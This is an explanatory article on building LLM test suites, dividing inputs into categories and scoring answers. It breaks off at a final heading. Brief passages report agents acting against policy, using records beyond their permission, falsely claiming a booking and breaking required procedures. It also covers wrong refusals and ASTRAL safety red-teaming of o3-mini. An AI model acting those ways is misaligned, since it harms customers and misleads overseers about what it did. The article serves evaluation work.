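# Testing how language models behave across kinds of input, and measuring what a prompt change or fine-tuning does

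## What is tested, and why every version gets the same questions

Teams test a large language model with a fixed suite to find out how it behaves on different kinds of input, and whether a change has made it better or worse. They collect a set of inputs, write a rule for each one that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and give the same full set to every version they consider using. An *item* is one input together with its scoring rule. A *category*, which some papers call a slice, is a group of items that share a kind of input, such as questions the system has no means of answering. The *suite* is the whole collection of items. The *harness* is the software that sends the items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. The *pass rate* is the share of items whose answers meet their rule.

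The terminology is not yet settled, because the field is young. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task", while the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it a "test item" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from nine countries and the European Union. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

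### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model takes in text, called the *prompt*, and generates more text, called the *completion*, with an element of chance (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). It generates the completion one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next step.

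A setting called *temperature* controls how each token is picked. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first is picked 88 percent of the time at T = 0.5, 73 percent at T = 1 and 62 percent at T = 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Sheng and Lu (2026) used this setting for their tests in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

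Most products put a standing instruction, the *system prompt*, before the user's message, and the model receives both. In an example from OpenAI's *Working with evals*, the system prompt is an instruction to sort a support ticket into hardware, software or other, and the user's message is "My monitor won't turn on - help!"

A test never examines the model alone. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), a paper on retesting systems built on language models, lists the parts whose change can alter results: the model, the system and user prompts, the generation settings, the surrounding program code and any external tools. These parts also interact. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 67.1 percent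 with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3 to 77.4 percent when the same instruction came with two worked examples. A version is therefore the whole combination of model, prompt and settings, and a team has to test them together.

### Ways to change its behaviour

A *prompt change*, the easiest kind of change to make, edits the instructions without changing the model. Either a person or an automatic optimiser can write the edit. An optimiser typically uses a second language model to propose rewordings and a score to choose which ones to keep.

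*Soft prompt tuning* adds vectors to a model's input instead of words. A vector is a list of numbers, and a model converts every token into one before processing it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short run of extra vectors in front of the input and adjusted their numbers by training on labelled examples. The model's own *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in its original training, stayed fixed. The trained vectors need not match any word, so people can't read them as an instruction. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to economical training methods, results for one mid-sized model stopped improving at about 20,000 trained numbers, or 0.002 percent of the model. However, the method only rivals full retraining in models of around ten billion weights.

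Lester and colleagues called their method "prompt tuning", which causes confusion because practitioners use the same words for rewriting text. When Anthropic's engineers write of teams that "tune their prompts" after a new model comes out, they mean the wording. Some authors call text prompts "hard" and vector prompts "soft". Anyone can read an edited text prompt, undo the edit, or send the prompt to a model behind a commercial interface. Using trained vectors requires access to the model's input layer, so a team usually has to run the model itself, and the vectors are of little use if the team switches to a different model.

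*Fine-tuning* changes a model's weights through further training on chosen data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are pairs of a prompt x and a good response y, and training lowers the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 0.5 gives only 0.7, so the model learns to imitate the examples, including their flaws. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, a reward function r(x, y) scores it, and training raises the average reward. For a help desk, supervised fine-tuning would use transcripts of good replies, while reinforcement learning would need a way to score any reply the model writes.

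Either kind of training can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a widely used addition. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps an original weight matrix W₀ frozen and uses W₀ + (α/r)BA in its place, where α is a fixed scaling factor and training changes only A and B. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is set to 8, 16 or 32. If d is 4,096, a common width for a model with 8 billion weights, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many.

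But the number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. The added matrices affect the calculation for every input, just as a system prompt precedes every message. A change aimed at billing questions can also alter the answers to everything else, so a test suite has to include questions the change wasn't meant to affect.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

A conventional software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct result. If they differ, the program has a bug. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) summarizes this pattern as "expected == actual", but it fails almost immediately when applied to language models.

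The same input can produce different outputs, which is the reason OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives for calling traditional software tests insufficient. The variation is deliberate above temperature 0, but some remains at temperature 0. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, attributes the remainder to hardware arithmetic, differences between sampling programs and the way servers batch requests.

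The expected output isn't fixed either. Commey gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which are equally right but which a string comparison would treat as different. Often nobody has written down what a good answer is, and a reply short enough for one customer is too short to help the next. Each test item therefore has a scoring rule instead of a model answer to match word for word. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies the same idea to repeated tests. It accepts new wording, but the rerun has to catch new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data.

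A version that is better overall will usually still fail some items that the old one passed. Software engineers call a decline after an update a *regression*. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, calls a change in a single result a *negative flip* if the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and a *positive flip* if the reverse is true.

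Sheng and Lu counted negative flips between successive releases of small open models. From Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) to Qwen3 (8 billion), the score on the school maths problems of GSM8K rose by 3.1 points, yet Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. The exam had 3,000 questions, so the net gain was 63 questions, which implies about 428 positive flips. In total, more than a quarter of the questions changed result.

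Some of this churn is probably guesswork. Qwen2.5 got only about 42 percent of the exam right, with no room to reason before it answered, and a model that is torn between two options may land on the other one after almost any change. On the maths problems, where it already solved roughly nine in ten, the loss was 2.6 percent of earlier passes. But guesswork cannot be the whole story. Ma and colleagues ran each of their inputs twenty times at temperature 0.7, and 63.8 percent of the regressions fell on inputs where the model had given the same label every time. (Another of their figures is weaker than it sounds. In 87.9 percent of the cases where accuracy rose, at least one formerly correct answer went wrong; with 174 or 1,000 inputs in a test, one is not many.)

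One failed item is therefore not enough to establish a bug. Ma and colleagues propose that a regression test should fail only when a category's score drops by more than a set threshold, because single items flip too easily and the overall average is too coarse to show where the problem is. Anthropic seems stricter. It recommends keeping a separate set of regression tests with a pass rate near 100 percent and treating any decline as a sign that something has broken. This can work for items the system passes reliably, though the GSM8K losses suggest that a few of even these will fail after a change of model.

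### From software testing to language models

Software engineers have long rerun old tests after each change, often to make sure that bugs they had fixed did not come back. In 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, applied a related idea to language processing: behavioural testing, which looks only at a system's inputs and outputs. Their tool, CheckList, sorted test inputs by linguistic capability and by type of test. In simple tests of one commercial program for judging the sentiment of a text, the failure rate was 0 percent for names, 15.0 percent for vocabulary and 76.4 percent for negation. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences. Developers had also been testing their models on different things. Before HELM, the 2022 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, the average model had results on just 17.9 percent of HELM's core test scenarios, and some prominent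 models had none in common. The HELM team ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and raised the coverage to 96.0 percent. Those models are long out of date, but the practice of giving every model the same questions under the same conditions has continued.

### An example suite and its three uses

A fictional help-desk assistant answers a software company's customers using the company's help documents. Its test suite has 400 items in four categories. In one category, the assistant has to return data as JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read.

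| Category | Items | Share of suite | An acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 160 | 40% | gives the correct information |
| Requests to extract data as JSON | 100 | 25% | is valid JSON with the right values |
| Questions the documents cannot answer | 80 | 20% | admits that the answer is not there |
| Requests the assistant should refuse | 60 | 15% | declines |

Running the suite on a single version gives a profile of four pass rates, one for each category, which shows where the assistant is and isn't dependable. Separate rates matter because the categories differ in size. One item changes the overall pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point but the refusal pass rate by 1.7 points, so a problem with refusals that barely moves the overall rate is easy to see in the refusal rate.

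The same suite can also compare models. If a cheaper model comes out, the company can test it on its own billing questions, which public benchmarks don't include. Anthropic's engineers write that a team with such tests can move to a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of work. They offer no measurements, but it is easy to see why the tests would save time, since the questions and scoring rules already exist.

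The help-desk team now needs to compare a new system prompt with the old one it would replace. The assistant with the old prompt, now in use, is the *baseline*, and the assistant with the new prompt is the *candidate*. Both versions answer all 400 items with the same model, documents and temperature. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* calls for this before-and-after check whenever the model, the prompt templates or the method of searching the documents changes, and after any major update to the documents.

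Both versions have to get the same questions. If the baseline and the candidate answered different batches of 400, one might have a higher pass rate only because its batch was easier. Counting flips also requires both versions' answers to the same item. The scoring must stay the same too. The International Network wants identical criteria and graders in every comparison, although it lets prompts differ between models when the aim is to see each model at its best. In the help-desk test, only the prompt differs, so any difference in the results that is too large to be due to chance must come from the prompt.

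## How to divide the inputs into categories and write the test cases

The fictional help-desk team first listed what the assistant must do and must not do, turned each entry into a property that someone could check, and grouped the properties into categories. It collected its 400 questions after that. Logged questions are easy to export, but they include few examples of what users seldom ask, and many of the things an assistant must never do involve those rare requests.

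Anthropic's engineers say that writing tests early also helps because it makes the team spell out the behaviour it expects. They mention Descript, which makes video-editing software and tested its assistant on three demands: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". "Do it well" is too vague to score as written. A requirement can be checked when two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it passes. For the help desk, "be careful with customer data" might become "the reply contains no name, address or invoice belonging to anyone but the person asking".

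### Categories and tags

A useful category groups items that are likely to fail together and need the same fix. The help desk's four categories do this fairly well. For example, a drop in valid JSON and a drop in refusals have different causes, and different people would probably fix them. Finer categories locate a problem more precisely but contain fewer items each. A later section explains how many items a reliable comparison needs.

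Each item belongs to one category, so the four counts add up to 400. Each item also has *tags* for its language, length, difficulty and intent (what the user is trying to get done). A billing question in Spanish from someone who wants to cancel counts towards the pass rates for billing, Spanish and cancellation.

If most of the items tagged as Spanish are also requests the model should refuse, a low pass rate on them may have nothing to do with Spanish, so the team should check how tags and categories overlap while it is still choosing items. A person should assign difficulty tags from the question itself, for instance from the number of documents an answer has to combine. If "hard" just means "the baseline failed it", some of those failures were bad luck, and almost any candidate will seem to have improved on hard items.

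### Where the items come from

Usage logs are the best source for what people ask and how they phrase it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, combines a random sample of logs, which shows typical use, with a targeted review that can go straight to the complaints and abandoned conversations a random sample would mostly miss. The important failures then become tests. LangChain's *Agent Evaluation Readiness Checklist* also recommends having a domain expert read the logs, and puts understanding failures at 60 to 80 percent of the testing effort. LangChain sells tools for this kind of work and offers no data for the figure, but the advice is sound because a team has to understand a failure before it can write a good rule for it.

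Before a logged question can become a test case, someone has to remove personal details and then write a scoring rule. Logs also cover only what users have already tried, so experts supply the other cases. For example, a billing specialist knows that some customers change plans mid-month and then ask for a refund, even if nobody has asked the assistant about this yet. Past failures take the least work to turn into test cases, because the team already knows the input, the bad answer and what the answer should have been.

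Generated inputs can then fill the gaps. They are plentiful, and for that reason easy to misuse.

### CheckList's grid

A person or a model asked for "more test questions" tends to produce the same easy question many times over. The CheckList tool prevents this with a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and tolerance of typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

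- A *minimum functionality test* is a simple input with a known right answer, aimed at one behaviour.
- An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that should not matter, and requires the result to stay the same.
- A *directional expectation test* changes an input in a way that should matter, and requires the result to move in a stated direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to tweets aimed at airlines, the sentiment was not allowed to become more positive.

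The help desk can use its own categories as rows.

| Category | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | "Where do I find my invoice?" gets the right page | Misspelling "invoice" leads to the same page | Changing "monthly plan" to "yearly plan" changes the renewal date to match |
| JSON extraction | An email with one order gives one correct record | Adding a polite greeting leaves the record unchanged | Adding a second order adds a record and leaves the first alone |
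| Unanswerable questions | A question about an undocumented feature gets an admission | Rewording the question gets the same admission | Naming a documented feature instead gets an answer |
| Requests to refuse | A request for another customer's address gets a refusal | Claiming to be in a hurry gets the same refusal | Asking for one's own address instead gets help |

The last column is easy to neglect, but without it, an assistant that refused everything would go undetected, because it would pass both of the other refusal tests.

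Results for the same capability can also differ between columns. The commercial sentiment program made no errors on simple tests of names, but its classification changed in 20.8 percent of cases when Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another, such as Canada for Cuba. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

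Filling the grid by hand is slow. In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate that writing five to seven templates takes about an hour, and those templates cover only one or two capabilities. A template is a sentence with slots. One of theirs has six slots, each with two to eight possible expressions, which combine to produce 864 sentences such as "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." All 864 test negation, so a suite that included every one of them would measure very little else.

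In *AutoTestForge*, a language model writes the templates and several models vote on whether each sentence has the right label. This saves labour, but if the models all misread a sentence in the same way, they can outvote a correct label. Such sentences are the most valuable ones to keep, so a person should look at the disputed cases.

### Tests that need no right answer

Invariance and directional tests are forms of *metamorphic testing*, an older software engineering technique for cases where the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the oracle problem. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) uses a search engine as an example of how to get around it. Nobody knows how many results a search for "software" should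 return, but it should return more than a search for "software testing". If it doesn't, something is wrong.

In their notation, P is the model, x an input, f a change to the input and g the change that should follow in the output. The test passes if

P(f(x)) = g(P(x)).

In the JSON example, f adds a second order to the email and g adds a second record to the data. In an invariance test, g changes nothing. The search example needs "greater than" instead of the equals sign. Any relation between the inputs and outputs will work, as long as the team can state it in advance.

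These tests can run in very large numbers because no one has to write answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) ran about 560,000 of them on three models, using 36 relations. *LLMORPH* (2026), an open-source tool, also implements 36 relations, from a collection of 191.

A metamorphic test checks consistency, however, and a model can be consistently wrong. An assistant that gives the same false renewal date to every wording of a question passes every invariance test. The relation can also be mistaken. Racharak and colleagues turn "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" as an example of a negation that should reverse or adjust the answer. The two questions mean nearly the same, so a test that required the opposite answer would fail a correct model.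 Another of their edits imitates a typing error by turning "tired" into "tried", which is a different word. A language model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the team should send the unchanged input twice to find out how often the result changes without any edit.

### Crossing features: the ASTRAL tests of o3-mini

A grid can have more than two dimensions. In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues tested a beta version of o3-mini before its release (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). Their tool, ASTRAL, crossed 14 safety categories (such as terrorism, self-harm and privacy violation) with 6 writing styles (such as slang or misspelling) and 5 persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). A language model wrote 15 inputs for each combination, 6,300 in total, drawing on stored examples and that month's news. Each input is automatically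 tagged with its category, style and technique. There are 450 inputs per safety category, 1,050 per style and 1,260 per technique, and each style appears equally often in every category.

A judge model, GPT-3.5, marked 73 replies as unsafe and 22 as unclear. The researchers read those 95 and confirmed 55 as unsafe. Of these, 29 were in the category for politics and controversial topics and 10 in terrorism and organised crime. The other twelve categories had 16 between them.

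A filter in front of the model blocked 2,457 of the inputs, so the results for 39 percent of the suite describe the filter and not o3-mini. Nobody read the replies that the judge model passed, so the true number of unsafe replies may be higher than 55. The lead of politics may also be narrower than it looks, because many of those inputs concerned one event, Donald Trump's pardons for the January 6 offenders, and a single weakness on that subject could account for a good part of the 29. Generated items often cluster like this, and someone has to read the failures to notice it, because a count hides it.

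### Starting from the rules in the prompt

For a team with a system prompt, much of the list of requirements already exists. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, built a tool that takes a prompt and works through these steps:

1. A language model extracts a description of valid inputs, so that the tests resemble what the system will really receive.
2. It extracts the rules that any output must obey, each of which has to be checkable without seeing the input.
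3. It writes an inverse of each rule, a statement that contradicts it.
4. It generates test inputs from both the rules and their inverses.
5. A judge model decides whether each output complies with the prompt.

One sample prompt asks for a word's part of speech and tells the model to return only the tag. The inverse of a rule like this directs the generator towards inputs that make a single tag hard to give, such as a sentence with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb.

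Sharma and colleagues applied the tool to 22 prompts and ran the tests on four models. For comparison, they had the same language model write tests directly from each prompt, with detailed instructions on good testing. The *PromptPex* tests produced more rule-breaking outputs on every model, and the tests from inverse rules produced more than those from the plain rules. The difference was most useful on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four, which rarely broke a rule on the comparison tests. On average, 89 percent of the extracted rules were actually in the prompt.

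In the other 11 percent, the model tended to invent a rule where the prompt gave none. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles did not specify whether an article could belong to two categories. A team that reads the extracted rules may find such a gap before running any tests.

A high failure count doesn't always mean a test is good, because the judge model's mistakes can add to it. The tool checks compliance, not correctness, so an output that names the wrong part of speech in the right format passes. It handles only single inputs and can't generate documents to go with a question, so for the help desk it could write tests for the JSON format but not for whether an answer agrees with the help documents.

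### Letting a search find the categories

People choose categories by what the inputs have in common, but a model's failures may group differently. CASPER, a system by Muse and colleagues, instead looks for groups in the records of how the baseline behaved. They tried it on a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. The test suite was the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports.

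CASPER uses each task's log to compute ten numbers that describe how the work went, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how concentrated the edits were in one file. An evolutionary search then divides the 500 tasks into groups. It starts from random divisions and scores each on three measures: whether the tasks in a group mostly passed or mostly failed, how similar their logs are, and how distinct the groups are. It keeps the better divisions, combines pairs of them, moves a few tasks at random, and repeats for thousands of generations. This produced 52 to 60 groups of 5 to 19 tasks each.

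When someone changes the model or the prompt, CASPER runs only one to four tasks from each group on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes then predicts whether the whole group has got worse, based on the change in those tasks' failure rate and the share of the group they represent. CASPER ranks the groups from most to least likely to have regressed.

In CASPER's average group, 97 to 98 percent of the tasks had the same result, compared with 74 to 84 percent for two standard clustering methods, Gaussian mixtures and HDBSCAN. This comparison favors CASPER, because its search optimized that percentage directly and the clustering methods did not. CASPER's groups also had the most similar logs on two of the three datasets, but Gaussian mixtures did better on the third.

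To evaluate the ranking, Muse and colleagues measured how quickly someone working down the list would find the regressed groups. CASPER beat a random order by 7.7 to 49.5 percent across two model changes and two prompt changes. However, a random order is easy to beat, and they reported only the best of twelve variants for each change. They counted a group as regressed if its failure rate rose at all, so one task failing by chance was enough.

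Categories of any kind are useful because an overall improvement can hide declines in some groups. One of the prompt changes raised the share of repaired faults from 37.8 to 62.4 percent, but 12 of the 60 groups got worse.

CASPER has not been tested outside software repair, and another field would need its own log measurements. It also needs a history of earlier changes to learn from. The help-desk team can easily run all 400 items, so it has little reason to rank them. A team whose tests each occupy an agent for an hour would gain more from ranking. But a group defined by patterns in a log has no natural name, so a result like "group 37 got worse" is harder to act on than "refusals got worse".

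### Equal numbers or the proportions of real traffic

ASTRAL gave every safety category the same number of inputs. Arrieta and colleagues had criticised earlier safety collections for having too few inputs in some categories. The alternative is to match the proportions in real traffic, so that a kind of request that makes up 2 percent of use gets 2 percent of the inputs.

If each category's share of the test cases matches its share of traffic, the overall pass rate estimates how often users get an acceptable answer. But rare categories then get few test cases. In a suite of 400, a category with 2 percent of traffic would get eight, and a single failure would move its pass rate by 12.5 points. Failures on rare requests are often the most serious. Giving every category the same number of cases lets a team examine each in the same detail, but the overall pass rate then has to be weighted by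 traffic to represent real users, as a later section explains.

It is probably better to set a minimum number of items for every category that matters and divide the rest by traffic. The help-desk team made this kind of compromise, giving billing 160 items and refusals 60, where an equal split would have given each category 100.

### Keeping the items out of training

A test loses its value if the model was trained on the answers. Arrieta and colleagues warn that developers may eventually train new models on published safety tests. A good score may then show only that the model has learned those particular prompts.

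One way to look for this is to reword the items. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 1,171 questions from sample exams that anyone can download. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, passed all 30 exams. The researchers then took questions that each model had answered correctly and altered them in six ways, such as substituting synonyms, reordering the options or adding irrelevant sentences. GPT-5 got 93.6 percent of its 515 variants right and Gemini 91.5 percent. Of GPT-5's 33 errors, 12 were on variants that replaced the correct option with "none of the above".

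This is decent evidence against pure memorisation, since a model that had only stored the wording would have done far worse, but memory may still have played a part. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers selected questions that the models had got right, and a few of those answers will have been lucky. Rewording unpublished questions of the same difficulty would have shown how large a drop to expect without memorisation.

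A private suite is safer, but it can also leak from inside the team. If an engineer pastes a failed item into the system prompt as a worked example, or adds it to the fine-tuning data, the engineer has given the answer to the version under test. Each team therefore needs a *held-out set* of items that nobody uses to write, choose or train that version. Variants of a question have to stay together, because a held-out question is no longer fresh if another wording of it is in the training data. Even a well-guarded set loses value as it is reused, for reasons discussed under the measurement of prompt changes.

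### Adding and retiring items

A test suite has to change as the product does. Sharma and colleagues link every generated test to the rule behind it, so a team can add tests when a rule is introduced and remove them when it lapses. Tests written by hand can be linked in the same way, and each test should record its requirement, its source and the date it was added.

A change to the suite can look like a change in the system. Suppose a suite has 200 items and the system passes 90 percent. If the team adds 50 harder items and the system passes half of them, the pass rate falls to 82 percent, although the system hasn't changed. To prevent this confusion, the team gives each edition of the suite a version number and never compares pass rates across editions. When it adds items, it runs the current baseline on them too. To track results over a longer period, it uses only the items that all the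 editions share. It never edits an item in place, but retires the old item and adds the corrected version as a new one.

Test cases that every version passes no longer help choose between versions, but they can still show when a change breaks something. They can move to a separate regression suite. Anthropic recommends keeping one, and Descript runs one alongside its suite for measuring quality.

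The ASTRAL tests of o3-mini used 6,300 new inputs as well as the 3,780 generated in November 2024. Reusing the old inputs allowed a comparison with earlier models. They had drawn 752 unsafe replies from GPT-3.5, 166 from GPT-4 and 215 from GPT-4o, and they drew 32 confirmed ones from o3-mini, which was helped by a filter that the earlier models lacked. But the old suite found only 4 unsafe replies on politics, and the new suite, which included news current at the time, found another 29.

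## How to score the answers

An item's scoring rule can be program code, a comparison with a reference answer, written questions for a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers), or instructions for a human rater. Anthropic's documentation tells teams to choose the fastest and most reliable method, and ranks code first. Code costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, but it can only test what someone can specify exactly. Judge models and people can assess almost any answer, but people are slow and expensive, and judge models make mistakes, often in the same direction.

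### Code, references, judges and people

A *fixed check* tests something a program can verify, such as whether the output is valid JSON, has the required fields, or includes a citation. For the help desk, code can confirm that a cited help page exists, but not that the page supports the claim. Fixed checks can also reject good answers. Anthropic's engineers mention coding tasks whose tests looked for a script at a file path that the instructions never gave. They recommend writing a known good answer for every item and running the checks on it before using the item.

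*Comparison with a reference answer* suits short facts, such as a renewal date or an invoice total, once the code treats "1,200.00" and "1200" as the same number. For longer text, a looser rule can count shared words. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared a judge model with five alternatives, including rules of this kind, for checking whether titles recommended by a model were in a catalogue. The judge's overall rate was off by at most 7.5 percentage points in any catalogue, while each alternative was off by at least 28 points in at least one. On the Yelp catalogue, however, a rule that compares the sets of words in two titles did slightly better than the judge, so a simple rule is worth trying first.

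A *judge model* reads the answer together with a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Narrow yes-or-no questions are easier to check than a mark out of ten. For a question the documents don't answer, the rubric might include one item on whether the reply makes this clear and another on whether it then gives an answer anyway.

*Human raters* are the standard for checking other scoring methods. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained raters compared pairs of answers on five criteria and explained each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, and raters were paid $25 an hour. At that rate, 400 items would take 80 hours and cost $2,000 per version. Pass-or-fail grading would be quicker, but few teams could afford it after every prompt edit.

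The help desk can combine the methods.

| Category | Scoring method |
|---|---|
| Billing questions | Code compares dates and amounts with a reference; a judge checks the explanation |
| JSON extraction | Code parses the output and compares each field with a reference |
| Unanswerable questions | A judge checks for an admission and for invented answers |
| Requests to refuse | A judge checks whether the reply gave what the user asked for; people read the doubtful cases |

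### Refusals

A scoring rule for refusals should test whether the reply gave the user what they asked for. Searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" is a poor way to detect a refusal, because an assistant can apologise and then supply an address it was forbidden to give, or apologise for a delay and then answer a billing question.

There are two errors to count. *Wrong compliance* is helping with a request that the assistant should have refused, and the 60 refusal items measure it. *Wrong refusal* is declining a legitimate request. It can only appear on the other items, so the harness has to check the billing and JSON answers for refusals too. A more cautious prompt will often reduce wrong compliance and increase wrong refusal. If a team adds the two counts together, the total can stay the same when a prompt change prevents ten leaked addresses but turns away ten more customers with legitimate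 requests.

### All checks passed, or a share of them

When an item has several checks, the team has to decide how to combine them into a score. Anthropic describes requiring every check to pass, requiring a weighted total above a threshold, or a mixture of the two. The choice can change which version scores higher. Suppose two versions each extract ten records, with five fields to check in each record.

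| | Results on ten records | Share of checks passed | Records with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6 records have 5 correct fields, 4 have 1 | 68% | 60% |
| Version B | 2 records have 5 correct fields, 8 have 4 | 84% | 20% |

Version B gets more fields right, but a billing program that needs all five fields to be correct would reject 8 of version B's records and only 4 of version A's. If a person corrects each record by hand, version B is probably better, since it leaves 8 fields to fix instead of 16.

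Requiring an answer to pass every check also gets stricter as the list grows. If each check passes 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, an answer passes all of five checks 77 percent of the time and all of ten 60 percent of the time. A team that adds checks will see its pass rate fall even if the assistant hasn't changed. For most products, it makes sense to count an item as passed only if it meets every essential check, and to use the share of checks passed to find out what went wrong. Some checks should never be averaged with others. For example, a reply that discloses another customer's invoice fails even if it is polite and well formatted.

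### Agents: the end state and the steps

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by changing a booking. It may write "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists, so the scorer has to check the database as well as the conversation.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, against policy, and the conversation ended pleasantly. The judge model, which read the conversation, passed it, but the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with a reference, failed it. Over all the conversations, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time.

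Im sorts the outcomes in a way that treats a refusal as a possible success:

| | Agent changed the data | Agent left the data alone |
|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a change | correct action | missed action |
| The task calls for no change | forbidden action | correct refusal |

Human raters confirmed 11 forbidden actions in a sample of 120 conversations. The main judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one occurred caught all 11 without using a model. The rule had an advantage because its inputs included whether each task called for a change, and the judges' inputs did not. But a team that writes its own items also has this information, so it makes sense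 to use it. The rule can't detect whether the agent changed the right booking, so comparing the databases is still necessary.

An agent can also reach a correct end state through bad steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect outcome scores by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that 48 broke at least one required procedure. Some of these breaches were minor, such as adding two prices without the required calculator. *GroundEval* (2026), a rule-based scoring system, gives a more serious example, in which an agent answers an engineer correctly but uses a record that only the sales team may read. GroundEval scores the answer and the steps separately.

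Requiring one exact sequence of steps would be too strict, since agents find valid routes that nobody planned. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. The steps worth checking are those required for a reason, such as confirming a customer's identity before issuing a refund.

### How often judge models are wrong

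The accuracy of a judge depends heavily on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on several collections of paired answers. The best judge, a different one in each case, matched the labels 90 percent of the time on LLMBar, whose pairs are designed to mislead, 86 percent on PandaLM and 74 percent on votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website.

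A single accuracy figure can also make a judge look better than it is. It is more useful to report *sensitivity*, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of bad answers that it fails. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. Most had a sensitivity above 96 percent and a specificity below 25 percent, so they missed more than three quarters of the bad feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was bad, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 92.5 percent of the time. Those models are now old and the task was hard, but accuracy can mislead any team whose assistant is usually right in the same way.

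Mikhailov and colleagues found something similar with twelve judges in seven languages. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human preference in 68.8 percent of cases. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 66.0 percent, largely because people rated most pairs as equally safe and equally truthful. The judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without that baseline. The judge still had some value, since it did much better than the baseline on a measure that gives rare labels equal weight.

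Reading a judge's explanations is a weak check on its verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write reasons that fit their own verdicts even when those verdicts contradict the human ones. Asking the same judge several times also helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In tests by Yang and colleagues, taking the majority of five votes from a small judge raised its accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

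### Length, position and a judge's own style

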